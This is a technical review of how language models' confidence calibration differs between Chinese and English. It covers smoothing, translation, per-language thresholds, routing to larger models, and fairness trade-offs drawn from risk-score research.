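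Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether smoothing helps in languages outside the training data. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised confidence in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy. Overconfidence increased in all five languages plotted in the paper, including Chinese. The table gives the average ECE over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU for models tuned on the OpenHermes instruction dataset.

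| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |

Smoothing removed most or all of the increase in ECE and hardly changed accuracy. But these small models answered only 37% to 44% of the questions correctly, so a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options will have a low ECE. Smoothing brought Gemma2-2B close to this, raising the average entropy of its probabilities from 0.95 to 1.67, where 2 would mean that all four options were equally likely. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that smoothing made the model's confidence more useful.

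Du and colleagues found no such benefit from smoothing. Overconfidence grew by 1.8 points outside English with smoothing and by 1.1 points without it, a difference within their margin for noise. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measured calibration averaged over languages, whereas Du and colleagues measured how much worse it was outside English. If smoothing lowers confidence equally in every language, it reduces overconfidence everywhere but doesn't change the difference between Chinese and English.

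### Translating or reasoning in English

A developer can also translate the input into English instead of adapting the settings to Chinese. Yao and colleagues had a small OpenAI model translate every MASSIVE request into English before sending it to the decision services. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the average English advantage in coverage fell from 8.6–11.7 percentage points to 0.8–1.4. They don't break this result down by language.

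The test may favour translation because the requests were originally written in English, so translating them back can recover the original wording. This happened with 18.4% of the requests, though the result held when the team excluded them. Requests originally written in Chinese may lose more in translation.

Another option is to keep the question in its original language and have the model reason in English. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in languages with little training text, their uncertainty estimates improved substantially, closing the gap with better-resourced languages. The researchers conclude that models largely understand questions in these languages but have trouble generating text in them. Chinese has far more training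 text, so reasoning in English would probably help less with Chinese questions.

English reasoning may not suit every question. *MlingConf* found that Llama-3.1 often did better on questions about a culture when the prompt was in that culture's language. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which English reasoning helped most when models used it selectively.

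Alfarano and colleagues found that internal probabilities worked best for smaller models, and stated confidence for larger ones. They also analyse how to choose thresholds for declining to answer in several languages. Each threshold applies to only one signal, so a developer who switches from probabilities to stated confidence has to set a new one.

### From Chinese to English

All these tests start from English. No published study seems to have set a threshold or temperature on Chinese answers and applied it to English ones, although a company that develops its system mainly for users in China would need to know whether this works.

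In Du and colleagues' results, models on average need a stricter threshold for accepting answers to reach 95% accuracy in Chinese than in English. Using the Chinese threshold in English would probably give more than 95% accuracy, but it would accept less than the 83.7% of answers accepted with the English threshold. The system would then send more correct English answers for checking than necessary.

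The direction could reverse on questions about China, which models often answer better in Chinese. A threshold set on Chinese answers to those questions might accept too many wrong answers in English. Researchers could test the first case with the items Du and colleagues already used, but the second requires questions that people wrote in Chinese and then translated into English.

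## Fairness when confidence means different things in two languages

Unequal calibration can harm people who use Chinese in several ways, depending on how a system uses the model's confidence. The table separates what researchers have measured in Chinese from what they can only infer.

| System | Harm | Measured in Chinese | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts automatically above a confidence threshold | Accepts more wrong answers | More errors among accepted answers when the threshold comes from English | What the extra errors cost people |
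| Sends low-confidence answers to a person | Holds back more right answers | Lower coverage than in English in three commercial services | How long people wait, and whether the reviewer's answer is better |
| Chat assistant | Makes wrong answers sound certain | More strong wording from GPT-4o in Mandarin | How often Chinese readers rely on it |

Yao and colleagues give a formula for the share of all requests that a service answers correctly but still sends to a person:

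correct but held back = accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate of accepted answers)

For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in English, this share is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949, or 22%. The paper gives no separate error rate for Chinese, but the service's rate was at most 8.1% in any language, so the share held back must be about 23% to 27% in simplified Chinese and 26% to 30% in traditional Chinese. For the Microsoft and Perplexity services, the possible range in simplified Chinese includes the English figure, so they may hold back no more right answers in simplified Chinese than in English.

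Yao and colleagues had no data on reviewers, waiting times or final outcomes. Review could even benefit Chinese users, because good reviewers would catch some of the model's mistakes.

Guardrails, which block messages that a model judges harmful, carry a similar risk. Du and colleagues found that on content-safety tasks, accuracy was 4.3 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.3 points lower. These averages cover 13 languages and are strongly influenced by Swahili, so we can only infer the risk in Chinese.

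### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Some systems save money by giving every question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one only if the small model shows low confidence. This is called routing, and passing a question on is called escalation. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing treats English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu equally. They did not test Chinese.

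The team paired a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with a larger one (3 to 4 billion) from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Both models in a pair answered the same multiple-choice questions on reading (Belebele), academic knowledge (MMLU-ProX-Lite) and topic classification (SIB-200). Confidence was the difference between the probabilities of the small model's top two options. The router pooled questions from all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

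The table shows the reading test results for two families. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the net number of right answers gained per 100 questions escalated.

| Family and language | Accuracy, small model alone | Questions escalated | Accuracy after routing | Right answers gained per 100 escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, English | 72.2% | 28.3% | 81.6% | 33 |
| Qwen3, Bangla | 38.8% | 55.3% | 58.1% | 35 |
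| Qwen3, Hindi | 43.0% | 58.7% | 64.3% | 36 |
| Qwen3, Urdu | 40.7% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 36 |
| Llama 3.2, English | 48.7% | 41.9% | 68.3% | 47 |
| Llama 3.2, Bangla | 30.1% | 67.7% | 47.6% | 26 |
| Llama 3.2, Hindi | 36.9% | 42.6% | 46.7% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2, Urdu | 31.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 25 |

With Qwen3, English questions reached the larger model half as often as questions in other languages, but escalation helped about equally in every language, so the difference is hard to call unfair. With Llama 3.2, escalation helped most in English, even though English questions reached the larger model least often.

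Across all nine combinations of test and family, the pooled router escalated 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages. Hossen and colleagues compared this with equal quotas, which escalate the least confident half of the questions within each language. Equal quotas raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages. English answers were the most accurate even with the pooled router. Equal quotas reduced overall accuracy little, if at all, since the difference could be due to chance in seven of the nine combinations.

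Speakers of the other languages got more help from the larger model but waited longer, because an escalated question runs through both models. When routing escalated half the questions, it cut total running time by only 3% for Qwen3 and 1% for Llama 3.2, compared with using the larger model alone.

On the knowledge test, the small models' confidence was almost useless for finding errors that the larger model would correct (an AUROC of 0.51). The small models got 63% to 86% of questions wrong even in the fifth where they were most confident. A router that relies on confidence leaves those questions with the small model, regardless of language.

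A pooled router would probably escalate slightly more questions in Chinese than in English, since models are usually a little less confident in Chinese. If confidence falls by less than accuracy, as it did in Du and colleagues' much larger models, the extra escalation won't fully make up for the extra errors. The results from the four languages tested don't show how large this effect would be.

### Three standards of fairness

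The debate over whether confidence scores treat groups equally began in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, and when these rates differ, making high-risk ratings equally accurate for both groups conflicts with giving both groups equal error rates.

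The same standards apply to a model's answers if the groups are languages and the outcome is whether an answer is right.

- *Equal calibration* means that answers with the same confidence are right equally often in both languages. Chouldechova's definition requires only this. The one that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* also requires the confidence to equal the share that are right. A model that is ten points overconfident at every level in both languages meets only Chouldechova's definition.
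- *Equal accuracy among accepted answers* means that answers above the threshold are right equally often in both languages.
- *Equal error rates* means that the system accepts the same share of wrong answers in both languages and rejects the same share of right ones.

Equal calibration in two languages doesn't guarantee equal accuracy among accepted answers. Suppose a system accepts a calibrated model's answers when their confidence is at least 90%, and the accepted answers mostly have 99% confidence in English and 92% in Chinese. About 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong in English and about 8% in Chinese.

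Even checking for equal calibration can mislead if the samples differ in size, a problem that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) raises for group comparisons in general. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidence near 80%, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about one point in a bin of 1,000 answers and about six points in a bin of 30. A developer with many English answers and few Chinese ones could therefore see a higher ECE in Chinese even if the model is equally well calibrated in both languages.

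### Why the standards conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration conflicts with one version of equal error rates. This version requires the average confidence of right answers to be the same in both languages, and likewise for wrong answers.

Let p be the model's accuracy, y its average confidence on right answers and x its average confidence on wrong ones. In a calibrated model, average confidence equals accuracy:

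p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If accuracy is 90% in English, x = 9 × (1 − y). If it is 80% in Chinese, x = 4 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model is certain of every right answer and gives every wrong one zero confidence. Without such perfect prediction, all the conditions can hold only if accuracy is the same in both languages. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal accuracy.

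Chouldechova's result concerns decisions made with a threshold:

share of wrong answers accepted = p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / a × (1 − r)

Here a is the accuracy of accepted answers and r is the share of right answers rejected. Suppose accepted answers are 95% correct in both languages and the system rejects 10% of right answers in both. Then the shares of wrong answers accepted are

English: 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.43

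Chinese: 4 × 0.05 / 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.19

| Out of 1,000 questions | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 800 |
| Right answers accepted | 810 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 100 | 38 of 200 |
| Answers sent for further checks | 147 | 242 |

An accepted answer has the same 5% risk of being wrong in either language. In English, the model makes half as many mistakes, but the system stops fewer of them, so English speakers are worse off when judged by error rates. Chinese speakers have to wait for further checks much more often.

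Forcing the error rates to match could make Chinese speakers worse off. If the system accepted 43% of wrong answers in Chinese too, while still rejecting 10% of right ones, about 85 of its 805 accepted answers (10.6%) would be wrong, more than twice the English rate.

The conflict can arise even when accuracy differs by less than ten points. Du and colleagues' models averaged 89.3% accuracy in English. If the system matched that figure in English and were 2.2 points less accurate in Chinese, with the other assumptions unchanged, it would accept 40% of wrong answers in English and 32% in Chinese.

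For a system that acts without supervision, equal accuracy among accepted answers seems the best standard, since it limits the risk that each user takes. It requires more checking in Chinese, which the operator should measure and staff for. A developer can reduce the conflict by making the model more accurate in Chinese, so that its accuracy in the two languages converges. A court has no equivalent option, because adjusting a risk score doesn't change how often each group reoffends.

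### Remedies and their costs

One common threshold needs no Chinese answers or language detection, but the developer has to leave a margin in English to protect Chinese users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold for 95% accuracy on 1,000 English requests from MASSIVE and applied it to the dataset's other 51 language versions. Accepted English answers were about one point more accurate than the target, so accuracy in another language could be only about one point lower than in English and still meet it. In Du and colleagues' tests, accepted answers were 1.9 points less accurate in Chinese. A developer could therefore aim for 97% in English, but the system would then send more English answers for checking.

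*A threshold per language* can restore the target accuracy in Chinese, but it doesn't give equal coverage. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the three services accepted 17 to 19 points more requests in English than in the average other language. The developer also needs marked answers in every language, and guaranteeing the target in all of them takes more than guaranteeing it in one. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that the risks add up. If thresholds for English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese each have an independent 10% chance of missing the target, the chance that at least one misses is

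1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

Keeping the total risk to 10% limits each threshold's risk to about 3.3%. By the calculation in the previous section, an error-free sample would then need 67 accepted answers per language instead of 45.

Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language of each request, which is difficult when the text is short or mixed. A request can have the same characters in simplified and traditional Chinese, and Chinese speakers often put English words into Chinese sentences, as in 帮我订个 meeting room ("book me a meeting room"). Even MASSIVE has mixed requests, such as the Swahili "hey siri saa ngapi", which asks for the time. Neither Du and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues measured how detection errors affect thresholds. A cautious system could apply the strictest relevant threshold to mixed text, but this would mean more checks.

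*Translating into English* avoids separate thresholds, but it adds a model call to each request and another source of errors. In Yao and colleagues' tests, translation nearly closed the coverage gap at a fixed threshold. But when thresholds were set for a 5% error rate, coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher in English than the average for the translated languages.

Those requests were originally in English, so the team also used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. When a service got both versions of a request right, it accepted the English version 25 to 33 percentage points more often. Translation can therefore help even when the original isn't in English, though Chinese requests would probably gain less because their coverage is already closer to that of English requests.

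The case for English is less clear on questions about local culture. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found that stated confidence was significantly worse calibrated on language-specific questions than on general ones, and that English was the most effective language. But in *MlingConf*, Llama-3.1 often did better in the language of the culture the question was about. A developer would have to test both Chinese and English on questions about China.

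*Training on marked examples in every language* treats languages more evenly but doesn't guarantee good decisions. Yao and colleagues tested a small classifier trained on examples from MASSIVE in every language. Among requests it got right in both languages, it accepted the English version only 1.8 percentage points more often on average, compared with 9 to 12 points for the commercial services. But in its worst language, 13.9% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the services.

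Training on examples in one language can also improve accuracy in others. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that training the model Laya on Portuguese examples raised its accuracy in every language version of MASSIVE, by 15 to 31 points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore train on whatever examples are available and use the money for Chinese to have Chinese answers marked, so that the threshold can be set from them.

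### Traditional Chinese, regional varieties and Cantonese

A single figure for Chinese can hide differences within the language. In Yao and colleagues' three services, coverage fell about twice as much from English to traditional characters as from English to simplified ones. MASSIVE's two Chinese versions are separate translations for mainland China and Taiwan, so differences in vocabulary or translation quality could explain part of the gap.

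*RegioZH* (2026) tested how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, and measured calibration using GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. When a question depended on a regional expression GLM didn't understand, it often gave a wrong answer high confidence, and its calibration varied strongly by region. Raising the temperature made GLM less overconfident and lowered its ECE, but didn't change its accuracy.

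Neither Du and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues included Cantonese as a separate language. Cantonese has its own words and grammar, so a threshold set on Mandarin text could fail on it in the way *RegioZH* describes. This is an inference until someone tests thresholds on Cantonese questions.

### How serious is the gap in Chinese?

The gap between Chinese and English is small compared with the gaps for Swahili or Tamil. The table gives averages for Du and colleagues' 25 models. The ECE figures cover all their test items, including some that differ between languages.

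| | English | Chinese | Swahili | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost from English | – | 2.2 points | 7.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Overconfidence added | – | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Wrong answers per 100 accepted | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| ECE | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Chinese is close to Russian, French and Spanish on these measures. A developer who can afford to mark answers in only one language would prevent more errors per thousand decisions by choosing Tamil or Swahili rather than Chinese.

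Three of the 25 models had a lower ECE in Chinese than in English, and two had the same ECE in both. But a lower ECE doesn't always mean that an English threshold is safe in Chinese. Logits-Sigma-1-Duo's ECE fell from 0.083 in English to 0.070 in Chinese. The model was underconfident on average over the 14 languages, and in Chinese its accuracy fell by more than its confidence. That can bring accuracy and confidence closer together while making high-confidence answers less reliable. Qwen2.5 had better option probabilities in Chinese than in English, but problems with extracting its answers may explain that result.

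One reason for concern is that Chinese has many more speakers than Tamil or Swahili. Every million accepted answers in Chinese contain 19,000 more errors than a million in English. Of the 25 models, 24 became more overconfident in Chinese. Developers may also be less likely to look for a problem in a language with so much training text.

The tests may also understate the problem for questions that people in China ask. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions written in many languages about the cultures of their speakers, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. ECE was 0.568 for ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite, 0.589 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.682 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, compared with 0.341 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high. These figures don't isolate questions about China, on which the Chinese models may do better. The difficulty of the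 questions could also account for much of the overconfidence.

On present evidence, the gap in Chinese is modest for translated questions, and its size on questions originally written in Chinese is unknown. It matters most where a system makes many decisions without review or where a single error could do serious harm. The choice of model can matter as much as the language. From English to Chinese, the change in overconfidence ranged from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2.2, depending on the model. Jeffan-31B-1710, the model whose overconfidence fell, ranks 17th on the English leaderboard, while the top-ranked model became 2.0 points more overconfident in Chinese.
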